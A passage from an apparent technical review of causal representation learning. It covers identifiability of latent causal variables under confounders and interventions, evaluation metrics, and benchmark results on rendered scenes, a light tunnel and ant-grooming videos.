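If b, e₁ and e₂ are independent and standard normal, g and w each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Now consider a model without the budget, in which heavier cows make the pasture greener through their manure:

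- w := n₁
- g := 0.8w + 0.6n₂

With independent standard normal noise, this model gives the same joint distribution of g and w. If the mixing function is also the same, the two models generate the same images. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks and human births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and we cannot tell which is true from the numbers of storks and births alone.

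One experiment may not distinguish the two models either. Both predict that if somebody sows grass at random, the greenness becomes independent of the cows' weight, and the weight keeps its old distribution. An experiment on the cows' diet would distinguish them. If a random diet gives cows a weight of w = 2, the average greenness of their pasture is 1.6 in the manure model and 0 in the budget model.

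The comparison is less direct when g and w are themselves hidden. Suppose the mixing is linear and each of the two experiments gives its target a variance of 4. In a linear model without confounders, at least one variable has no causes, and intervening on it changes only one squared term in the log density. Here each experiment changes two squared terms, so no linear model without confounders can explain all three sets of images if each experiment changed only one variable. But the manure model fits again if an experiment may have changed both variables. The data can therefore rule out a combination of assumptions without showing which is false.

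### What remains recoverable with hidden confounders

Li, Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, allow hidden confounders among the latent variables. In their example of electrical brain recordings from epilepsy patients, sleep affects how well a drug works, and socioeconomic factors influence both sleep and the choice of drug. Simulating recordings under a different drug requires separating the drug's influence from that of sleep.

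Confounders make this harder because they tie mechanisms together. Suppose that z₁ causes z₂, z₃ causes z₄, and a hidden variable influences both z₂ and z₃. The joint density is

p(z₁) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₁, z₂) p(z₄ | z₃)

The third factor includes z₁ and z₂ because they provide evidence about the hidden variable. A soft intervention on z₂ can therefore change both the second and the third factor. The other two factors cancel when one compares the result with ordinary data, so the comparison involves z₁, z₂ and z₃ but not z₄.

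With ordinary data and a separate soft intervention on each of z₁, z₂ and z₃, a method can learn versions of these three that contain nothing of z₄. The learned z₂ and z₃ may still be mixed with each other and with z₁, and the learned z₄ may contain some of the other variables.

Perfect interventions can do better. Suppose farmers in regions a and b sow grass at random, with different distributions qᵃ and qᵇ of greenness. The budget no longer influences the greenness in either region. It still influences the cows' weight, but in the same way in both, so that part cancels:

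pᵃ(x) / pᵇ(x) = qᵃ(g) / qᵇ(g)

The density-ratio argument for two perfect interventions on one variable therefore still holds under this kind of confounding. Li, Pan and Bareinboim simulated the four-variable model with two perfect interventions on z₃ and found that the learned variable was separate from the other three, as their theory predicts.

The CRID algorithm takes a causal graph and a list of interventions, and reports which true variables each learned variable may contain. It needs no images, so a researcher could use it to plan experiments. Under the theory's assumptions, the theorem guarantees that the separations CRID reports are correct, but not that it finds every possible separation.

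The researcher must already know the causal graph, including which latent variables share a confounder, and the target of every intervention. The confounders must affect the image only through the latent variables. If richer farmers also had newer barns in their photographs, their budget would violate this condition unless the barn was one of the latent variables. The method is useful to someone who suspects a particular confounder, but it can't be used to find unknown ones.

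### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Schölkopf and colleagues' principle of independent causal mechanisms combines modularity with the assumption that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. For example, altitude affects temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the temperature to expect at a given altitude should be about the same in both. In contrast, the distribution of temperatures and the altitude to expect at a given temperature both differ between the countries.

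The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the mechanisms. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this a main argument for the efficiency of causal models, since only part of the model needs to adapt when conditions change.

The hypothesis can also help find causal directions. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores each candidate graph by counting how many of its conditional distributions change between environments. For the two countries, an arrow from altitude to temperature requires one change, and the reverse arrow requires two. When shifts are sparse, this approach can determine the direction between two variables without restricting the form of their equations.

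Counting changed mechanisms can fail to reveal the causal direction when there are hidden confounders. Suppose farmers' budgets have a variance of 4 in a second country instead of 1. The variances of greenness and weight both rise to 3.4, and the slope for predicting either one from the other rises from 0.8 to 0.94. A model with an arrow in either direction must then include two changes, even though only the distribution of budgets changed.

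### A new camera or a new hospital

Schölkopf and colleagues observe that a change of camera view or lighting can alter every pixel even though it changes few causal mechanisms. This is true if the camera is one of the model's variables. Otherwise, a new camera changes the mixing function, which most theorems require to stay fixed.

In the earlier example, wetness z₁ and greenness z₂ produced two pixels, x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. Suppose the latent variables keep their distribution, but a new camera doubles the second pixel, so x₂ = 2z₂. Someone who assumes that one camera took all the pictures could explain both datasets by treating x₁ and x₂ as the latent variables. The distribution of x₁ is the same in both datasets, but its relation to x₂ differs, as it would after a soft intervention on x₂. This explanation fits the data perfectly, but it is wrong because x₁ is a mixture of wetness and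 greenness.

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* concludes that changes between environments can identify latent variables only if the model restricts what may change in the mechanisms and in the mixing function. It reviews one result for linear Gaussian latent variables in which the causal coefficients and the noise may all vary with an observed context. The variables can be recovered except for their order and scale, but this requires rich variation and one context in which the causal influences disappear.

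A new hospital may have different patients, prescribing habits, scanners and annotators. Invariant prediction can tolerate many of these differences as long as the mechanism of the target stays the same, but recovering all the latent variables requires more. Li, Pan and Bareinboim warn in the technical-report version of their work against treating a change of hospital as an intervention. A change of hospital and an intervention can occur together. For example, if two hospitals assign a drug by the same random procedure, their usual differences in prescribing it disappear from the comparison, but differences in their patients' sleep remain.

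### Interventions on several variables

Even deliberate interventions often affect more than their intended target. For example, genetic interventions can affect other genes, and a robot's action can change several things at once (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024, *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*). Methods that look for a change in a single mechanism can't directly use data from such interventions.

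Combining datasets can solve the problem. Suppose there are three latent variables, A, B and C, and three interventional datasets. The first changes A and B, the second A and C, and the third B and C. Let D be the change in log density relative to ordinary data, and let a, b and c be the contributions of the three mechanisms. Then

D_AB = a + b,  D_AC = a + c,  D_BC = b + c

and so

(D_AB + D_AC − D_BC) / 2 = a

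This isolates the change in A's mechanism, although that mechanism did not change alone in any dataset. If A and B had changed together in every dataset, no combination could have separated them.

Varici and colleagues represent each dataset's intervention targets as a row of zeros and ones, and their general condition requires as many linearly independent rows as latent variables. With linear mixing, soft interventions then recover each variable up to mixing with its ancestors. Perfect interventions recover the variables up to relabelling and rescaling if each one is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Interventions on single variables give the same levels of recovery, and the researcher does not have to know the targets. Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, also obtain recovery with linear mixing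 when the interventions cover sufficiently diverse combinations of the variables.

The method of Varici and colleagues requires a variable's mechanism to change in the same way in every dataset where that variable is a target. Otherwise the a in D_AB would differ from the a in D_AC, and the subtraction would fail. This requirement is plausible when a laboratory repeats a procedure, but two hospitals that revise their prescribing rules will rarely make the same revision.

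Ng and colleagues avoid this requirement and allow general mixing, but they need many environments and assumptions about the noise. An earlier theorem doesn't need those noise assumptions, but it recovers only an undirected network of dependencies and may leave each variable mixed with some of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects.

A researcher may only need to know which mechanisms changed. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) addresses this question for linear models, without recovering the full causal graph and the mixing function.

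### Recovering a coarser causal model

Interventions that cannot separate individual variables may still separate groups of them. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies pairs of images taken before and after a perfect intervention on an unknown group of latent variables. The noise in the other mechanisms stays the same across each pair, as in Brehmer and colleagues' work.

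One of their examples has five latent variables, which could describe a farm. Soil moisture affects the grass, and the grass affects how many cows graze there. The height of the sun and the colour of the barn also appear in the picture. There are three kinds of intervention:

| What the farmer sets | What can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | Grass, cows | Moisture, sun, barn |
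| Grass and cows | Grass, cows | Moisture, sun, barn |
| Cows and moisture | Moisture, grass, cows | Sun, barn |

Two variables belong to the same block if every intervention that can change one can also change the other. The blocks here are the moisture, the grass with the cows, and the sun with the barn. The theorem guarantees that the data determine these blocks and the causal arrows between them. A researcher could therefore learn that moisture affects the block containing the grass and the cows, but not that it affects the cows through the grass. The block containing the sun and the barn is recoverable even though nobody intervened on either.

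Another theorem lets us recover the grass by itself. The first two interventions leave the same variables unchanged, and the grass is the only target they share. Its new value is therefore independent of everything in the first image, which distinguishes it from the number of cows. But we can't learn from this theorem how the grass causally relates to other variables.

Both theorems require independent noise, which rules out hidden confounders, but neither requires the researcher to know the number of latent variables or to intervene on each one separately. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh demonstrate learning only on a toy problem and leave a scalable method to future work.

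### Which actions count as interventions?

A causal model makes predictions about interventions, but people perform actions. The dialogue between Sofia and Omar showed how somebody can protect any model by deciding afterwards which actions counted as interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding rules together lead to this result:

- An action counts as an intervention if it has exactly the effects the model predicts for that intervention.
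- An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
- An action does not count if it creates dependencies that the causal graph rules out.

If a researcher gives up one of the rules, an experiment can refute the model. For example, the researcher can decide in advance to count only perfect interventions, even when a soft intervention would explain the result.

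Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with total cholesterol, the sum of a harmful and a protective type. In their simplified model, the two types are independent with variance 1, and the disease score is twice the harmful type minus the protective type, plus noise. In ordinary data, one extra unit of total cholesterol predicts a disease score half a unit higher. But adding one unit of the harmful type raises the score by two, and adding one unit of the protective type lowers it by one.

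If these actions count as interventions on total cholesterol, the model is wrong. But under the four rules, a defender of the model can say that the actions also changed the mechanism of the disease. A feature learned from images could have the same defect. For instance, a single number for "vegetation" might add together grass and trees, which affect the animals differently.

Another option is to count only the simplest action that sets a variable to the desired value. Suppose there are three positions on the left, and all but the middle one win a prize. A model that only distinguishes left from right predicts a two-thirds chance of winning on the left. This is correct if the simplest action is to choose a left position at random, but wrong if the simplest action is to take the shortest walk and that always leads to the middle position.

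Even a theorem that guarantees the latent variables are identifiable may assume that each training dataset reflects a change to only one variable, while a later action could change several learned variables at once. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore argue that valid predictions require assumptions about every action the model is meant to cover, not just those in the training data. They also reject the idea of a single true representation. If every action changes only one latent variable, a relabelled and rescaled version of the variables supports predictions equally well. A constant that ignores the image also satisfies their definition of a causal representation, so researchers need further criteria for a useful one.

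### Can modularity be tested without assuming the variables?

Modularity alone restricts the data too little to be testable. One can write the joint density of any set of learned variables as a product of conditional distributions, with the variables in any order. If an action changes some of these conditional distributions, one can say that it intervened on those mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues show that some causal model can always reproduce the observed distributions in this way, as long as every action changes the distribution of the learned variables. A test needs a further restriction, such as a limit on how many mechanisms each action may change.

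Labels for the variables make testing easier. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) uses the fact that a perfect intervention makes a variable independent of its former causes. In the paper's artificial dataset, A causes B, and 1% of the 40,000 training examples come from interventions on B. A network trained by ERM predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data but only 58.56% after interventions on B, about the same as always guessing A's more common value. Its features for A and B were still strongly dependent after the interventions, although A and B themselves were independent. If the researchers had not known that the interventions were perfect, the dependent features could also have meant that the interventions were soft.

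Researchers can check one prediction of modularity without using latent variables. If two changes affect different mechanisms, the earlier formula pʳ(x) pᶠ(x) / p(x) gives the density of images when both occur. Researchers can collect such images and compare their density with the formula's prediction, using classifiers to estimate the density ratios.

This check can also detect some hidden confounders. In the farm example with the hidden budget, suppose one dataset has random sowing and another has random diets, each giving its target a variance of 4. The formula then produces a function that grows without limit as greenness and weight move in opposite directions, so it cannot be a probability density. We can therefore tell that the assumptions fail before anybody collects the combined dataset. But the failure would not show whether a confounder, a shared mechanism or a different camera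 was responsible.

Passing the check supports modularity only for that combination of changes. Yi and colleagues note that two models can match under every observed condition and still differ under a new one.

### How the approaches compare

The table covers the typical theorems, with the recovery of latent variables divided by the kind of data it uses.

| | Causal feature learning | Invariant prediction | Latent variables from one dataset | Latent variables from interventions | Latent variables from pairs |
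|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Images with responses, plus experiments on selected images | Labelled examples from several known environments | Images, sometimes with a recorded variable such as the country | Separate image sets for different interventions | Two images of each scene, before and after a change |
| Interventions | An experimenter chooses which image to show | Nobody has to intervene, but environments must differ in the right ways | None | Perfect ones usually for full recovery; soft ones usually leave some mixing | Perfect ones for the causal graph; augmentation can be enough for blocks |
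| Hidden confounding allowed | Yes, between image and response | In restricted forms | Usually not, except in some theorems that restrict the mixing | Usually not; possible with a known graph and known targets | Yes for some blocks, but not for the causal graph |
| Modularity required | Showing a different image must not change the hidden variables or the response mechanism | The target's mechanism, or at least its average outcome, must stay the same | Not to find the variables, but needed to predict interventions | Untargeted mechanisms and the mixing function must stay the same | The same, and the noise in untargeted mechanisms must also stay the same |
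| What is recovered | Groups of images with the same effect | Stable predictors, and some or all direct causes under stronger conditions | Often mixtures; single variables under strong restrictions | Single variables and their graph, or mixtures | Single variables and their graph, or blocks and a coarser graph |
| What the data can refute | Equal effects within a group, by testing more of its images | Stability across the observed environments | The assumed form of the model, if no such model fits | Combinations of assumptions about confounders, targets and mixing | Combinations of assumptions about what changed and the mixing |

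## Do these methods recover causes from real images?

The theorems describe what a method could learn from ideal data. To check what a trained network has learned, researchers need to know the true latent variables, which ordinary photographs don't include. Most tests of recovery therefore use computer-generated scenes, and a few use physical experiments in which the researchers set the causes themselves.

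### Scoring a recovered variable

The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each of the n true variables with a different learned variable and averages the absolute correlations, using whichever pairing π gives the highest average:

MCC = max over π of (1/n) Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|

A score of 1 means that every true variable has a learned counterpart that is an exact linear function of it. Lower scores are harder to interpret. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and standard normal. A method that returns (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 has an MCC of 0.71, even though it has not separated the variables at all. Returning z₁³ and z₂³ gives an MCC of only 0.77, although this separates the variables as well as most theorems guarantee. If z₁ and z₂ instead have a correlation of 0.8, a method can score 0.9 by returning z₁ twice.

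Another score, R², is the share of a true variable's variance that a second model can predict from the learned variables. For the sum and difference above, R² is 1, because the two together determine z₁ and z₂. A high R² with a low MCC often means that the learned variables contain the right information in mixed form. To test separation with R², researchers predict each true variable from each group of learned variables separately. R² should be high for the matching group and low for the others.

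Researchers usually score a learned causal graph by its structural Hamming distance, the number of differences between it and the true graph. Published values are not always comparable, because some researchers count a reversed arrow as one error and others as two. Researchers can also test a model's predictions by setting one variable and comparing the predicted values of the others with what happens. This test is closest to the purpose of a causal model, but researchers cannot tell from a wrong prediction whether the variables, the arrows or the equations were at fault.

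### What happens in rendered scenes

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, describe a trade-off between realism and exact scoring. Simple synthetic scenes allow exact scoring but don't look like photographs. With real datasets, researchers usually have to measure success on another task, such as classification, which does not show whether a method found the causes. To narrow this gap, Chen, Deng and colleagues built a dataset of about 200,000 detailed images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic. They wrote the causal graph for each scene and rendered it with software, so they know every latent variable.

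They first ran existing methods without adjusting the data to suit them. The table gives averages over three scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it enters a liquid or solid.

| Method | Status of its assumptions | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | Labels supply the true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | Too few environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
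| Mechanism sparsity | Nothing makes the causal graph sparse | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Multi-view | Met, but guarantees only blocks | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Contrastive learning | Met, but guarantees only blocks | 0.43 | 0.97 |

The supervised network's results show that the images contain the information. Three of the other methods captured most of it, but none separated the variables well. This is expected for the multi-view and contrastive methods, since in theory they are guaranteed to recover only blocks of variables.

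The sufficient-change method is meant to recover single variables, using differences between environments. It needs 2n + 1 environments, where n is the number of latent variables that vary between them, and these scenes had only four. When Chen and colleagues rendered 40,040 new images of the spring with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved. In another test they gave the method wrong environment labels, and its R² fell to −6.8, meaning its mean squared error was nearly eight times the variance of the true values. This is good evidence that the theoretical condition matters in practice, at least for rendered images.

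Video was harder. Five methods designed for sequences scored an MCC of at most 0.25 on videos of a falling object and of a robot. The researchers suggest that the falling object's movement was difficult to learn because the object was small.

The training task matters too. Li and colleagues tested this on two CausalVerse scenes by keeping a method's causal constraint fixed and changing only the task. On images of the ball and slope, which have seven latent variables, the MCC was 0.48 when the network reconstructed image features, 0.62 with contrastive learning and 0.38 when it had to fill in hidden parts. R² stayed between 0.88 and 0.94, so the task mostly affected how well the network separated the variables. On robot video with 57 latent variables, the same tasks gave MCCs of 0.25, 0.36 and 0.08, respectively.

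The best task may depend on the constraint. In another comparison, which used a sparsity constraint, filling in hidden parts scored slightly higher than reconstruction (0.43 against 0.40). However, every network in these comparisons had some causal constraint, so the scores can't be used to measure how much the constraint itself helped.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* handles unmet assumptions by trying to recover blocks of variables rather than each variable separately. Suppose interventions act on a robot's shoulder and elbow in unknown combinations. The paper proves that the two joints can be recovered as a block if no other variable causes either of them and the interventions change the gradient of the log density in enough different directions. Its experiments on a simulated robot also violate two common assumptions, that the samples are independent and that the number of latent variables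 is known, but the learned block still kept significant information about the robot's pose.

### Dominoes with labelled states

Labels can replace some of these assumptions. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, start with simulated images whose variables already have names and measured values, such as the state of each domino in a row. Their method has four steps:

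1. Train an autoencoder with the value of every variable as a label, so that each learned variable matches a known one.
2. Set variables to verified values, and learn an increasing function for each variable that corrects the encoder's readings.
3. Use observational images to find which variables are directly linked, then use interventions to find the direction of each link.
4. Fit an equation for each variable, and use the equations to predict the results of new interventions.

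Because the first step uses labels, the experiments test what a researcher can do once the variables are known, not whether a method can discover latent variables in unlabelled images. The method also assumes no hidden confounders and that each intervention replaces one mechanism, and the simulated scenes satisfy both assumptions by design.

The main controlled test used seven variables linked in a chain. In its third step, the method looks for variables that become independent once others are known. In a chain, two variables become independent once any variable between them is known, whether the arrows all run from left to right or run outwards from another starting point. Any of the seven variables can be the starting point. Seven graphs therefore fit the observations equally well, and the direction of all six links remains undetermined.

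All versions began with the same 6,000 observational images and 896 interventions for correcting the readings. Ding and colleagues then added either 1,800 or 3,600 interventions, or the same number of extra observations. The method recovered the true graph in all three training runs with the added interventions, but all six links still had no direction with the extra observations. The theory predicts this lack of direction for tests based on independence alone, though additive noise models can sometimes do better.

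The method's strategy for choosing interventions did not save any data. Intervening on the variable with the most undirected links took 3,600 interventions in two of the three runs, while intervening on each variable in turn took 1,800 in every run. Success also depended on small differences in correlation. The method treats a correlation above 0.15 as a response to an intervention, and in two related experiments with one of the same encoders, correlations of about 0.153 in the wrong direction left a link undirected.

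A separate domino study recovered the graph in all eight runs using a stricter statistical rule, compared with four using fixed thresholds. The researchers had chosen the stricter rule by checking it against the true graphs of other runs, which would not be possible for a system whose true graph is unknown.

Reading the variables accurately was not enough to predict interventions well. Compared with the researchers' method, a version that also retrained part of the network that reads the variables had a smaller reading error (0.0114 against 0.0129) but twice the error in predicting how an intervention would change the other variables (0.0100 against 0.0050). Correcting the readings in the second step reduced the average prediction error, though the error fell in only two of the three runs. A straight-line correction did slightly better than a curved one for interventions of ordinary size.

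Results on the other simulated tasks were mixed. The learned graphs had no errors for a pick-and-place task and for dominoes with simulated collisions. The graph for a compressed spring had nine errors, and its area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of possible arrows, was 0.24. The area was 0.28 for a robot that pushes objects. The method of Brehmer and colleagues, which learns from pairs of images, made fewer graph errors on two tasks. Ding and colleagues report much lower average prediction errors than the competing methods on every task, but the averages leave out interventions for which a method could not make a prediction, for example because its graph still had undirected links.

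### A light tunnel with known causes

Camera images are a harder test, even when the scene is very simple. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge used a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. The image has five true causes: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights, and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set these values using causal models that matched each method's assumptions, so only the mixing function was outside their control.

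That function is simpler than those of many rendered scenes. Pixel brightness is roughly a linear function of the lamp's settings, except where the picture is overexposed. The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β

where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles and β accounts for the light that gets through even when the filters are crossed. Turning both filters by the same amount does not change this factor, but reflections from their frames reveal each angle at the edge of the picture. Different settings therefore produce different images, as the theorems require. A small network trained with labels recovered the settings with an R² of 0.98.

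The tunnel violates the common assumption that the latent variables determine the image exactly, because the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise. The strength of the noise depends on the filters, so it does not fit the usual model of independent noise added to each pixel. To measure the effect of the noise, Gamella and colleagues repeated every test on noise-free images that a simulator produced from the same settings.

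They chose one method from each of three families. The method of Buchholz and colleagues compares unpaired sets of images from different interventions. The multi-view method of Yao, Xu and colleagues matches recordings from different instruments, and CITRIS learns from video with labelled interventions. The table shows average scores over five runs for the Buchholz method and CITRIS.

| Method and score | Camera | Simulator |
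|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues: MCC | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Buchholz and colleagues: structural Hamming distance | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching variable | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a different variable | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The method of Buchholz and colleagues received 10,000 images from each of six environments, one observational and five with an intervention on a single setting. It did well on simulated images but failed on camera images, where each run produced a very different graph. The researchers gave each learned graph the same number of arrows as the true one, a number nobody would know outside a test like this. Since a reversed arrow counts as two errors here, a distance of 2 between the learned and true graphs means one wrong arrow, and 7.6 means an average of 3.8.

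Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise in the images. The choice of interventions may also matter, though it cannot explain the difference between the camera and simulator results, because both tests used the same kinds of intervention. Each intervention shifted the average of its target, and, as explained earlier, pure shifts do not identify a linear model. If the interventions left the target's causes in place, the theorem would not guarantee recovery even in the simulator.

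The multi-view method used the camera image as one view and sensor readings as the others. One set of sensors depended only on the lamp, and two other sensors each measured the angle of one filter. The researchers also specified which learned variables each pair of views should share. The method recovered the lamp's colours by matching the camera image with the light sensor readings, even though different colours can produce similar readings, which violates an assumption of the theorem. It failed to recover the filter angles by matching the image with the angle sensor readings, even though each sensor measures its angle almost perfectly.

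The problem was that the network processing the images did not learn to extract the angles, although it recovered them with an R² of 0.99 when the researchers trained it with labels. Using the simulator's noise-free images did not help much, so camera noise was probably not the main cause. A plausible explanation is that colours affect the whole picture, whereas the separate angles are visible mainly in faint reflections.

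CITRIS failed on both kinds of image, despite having labels for the target of every intervention and 80,000 training frames. The researchers used the version that learns to encode images and separate variables at the same time, so the result may not apply to the two-stage version that did well on rendered video. They also left out the original work's procedure for selecting the best model, because it uses the true variables and would not be available in practice.

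The researchers first ran each method on synthetic data like that of its original paper and searched over many training settings, so a software error is unlikely to explain these failures. Removing the noise made little difference for two of the three methods. Finding the right solution during training therefore seems to be a separate obstacle, even when the data would in theory determine the answer.

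### Accurate classifiers and inaccurate effects

Benchmarks of scientific images, such as the WILDS tests on tissue slides and satellite pictures, usually measure how often a classifier is right. But a scientist may want to use the classifier's answers to estimate a treatment's effect. Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, using the ant videos introduced earlier. They applied one of two kinds of microparticle, chosen at random, to one ant in each group of three, and filmed how much the other two groomed it. The dataset contains 44 ten-minute videos.

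Let T be the kind of particle and Y whether an ant is grooming in a given frame. The effect of the treatment is

E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Because the researchers assigned the particles at random, this equals the difference in average grooming between the two groups. The treatment is not confounded, so the only difficulty is measuring Y from the video.

Even a small error rate can badly bias the estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 frames from each group, with grooming in 30% of the treated frames and 20% of the others, so the effect is 10 percentage points. A classifier that misses 100 of the 300 grooming frames in the treated group and makes no other errors is 95% accurate, but the estimated grooming rate is then 20% in both groups and the estimated effect is zero. A classifier that misses 50 grooming frames in each group is just as accurate and gives exactly the right effect. Cadei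 and colleagues prove that an error rate of ε can bias the estimated effect by as much as ε divided by the smaller group's share of the data, which is at least 2ε.

To find out how much this matters in practice, they trained 6,480 classifiers on features from six large pretrained image networks, using experts' labels for some of the videos. They treated the effect calculated from experts' labels for all the videos as the true effect. They measured each classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on grooming and non-grooming frames. Some classifiers with a balanced accuracy above 95% still gave estimates that were wrong by up to 50% of the true effect in either direction. Above about 90%, balanced accuracy no longer indicated which classifiers would estimate the effect well.

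When experts had labelled only a few videos, picking those videos at random also produced less biased estimates than picking them by batch or by position under the camera. One pretrained network, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, did much worse than the others. The researchers suspect that its features captured too much of the background, because they differed most between labelled and unlabelled videos when those videos came from different positions.

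Rounding the classifier's probabilities to yes or no added further bias. Suppose the true probability of grooming is 0.6 in every treated frame and 0.4 in every other frame. The effect is then 0.2, but rounding turns it into 1. Across the trained models, rounding increased the average error in the estimated effect by far more than chance would explain.

It is better to choose a classifier by how closely its estimated effect matches the experts' on a small labelled sample than by its accuracy on that sample. In the most realistic setting, with few labels, Cadei and colleagues found that the classifier chosen this way underestimated the effect by 11%, compared with 18% for the most accurate one.

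The ant-grooming study did not use causal representation learning because no existing method suited its data. Methods based on interventions would require someone to control the grooming. Multi-view methods need pairs of frames known to show the same behaviour, and identifying those pairs would already require labels. Most theorems also assume continuous variables, but grooming is binary. One theorem covers discrete variables, but it requires them to affect the image much more than grooming does. Grooming has little effect because the ants occupy few of the pixels.

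Later studies have used the same videos to test ways of learning and judging representations. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) treats a learned representation as a measurement of the causal variables and trains 2,400 classifiers on features from DINOv2, one of the six pretrained networks. It estimates the effect with a statistical method that can adjust for recorded conditions such as the day and batch.

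The invariance penalty of Yao and colleagues, described earlier, gave the clearest improvement, removing most of the bias. It is designed for the problem that experts label whole videos, so the labelled frames are not a random sample of all frames. The method assumes that a given image has the same probability of showing grooming whichever video it comes from. This is plausible here because the experimenters controlled the lighting and camera, and the annotators did not know which treatment each ant had received. The method needs labels for some of the videos and a record of which video each frame came from. The result is a success for invariance on scientific images, but the method improves the measurement of a behaviour experts had already defined and does not discover new causal variables.
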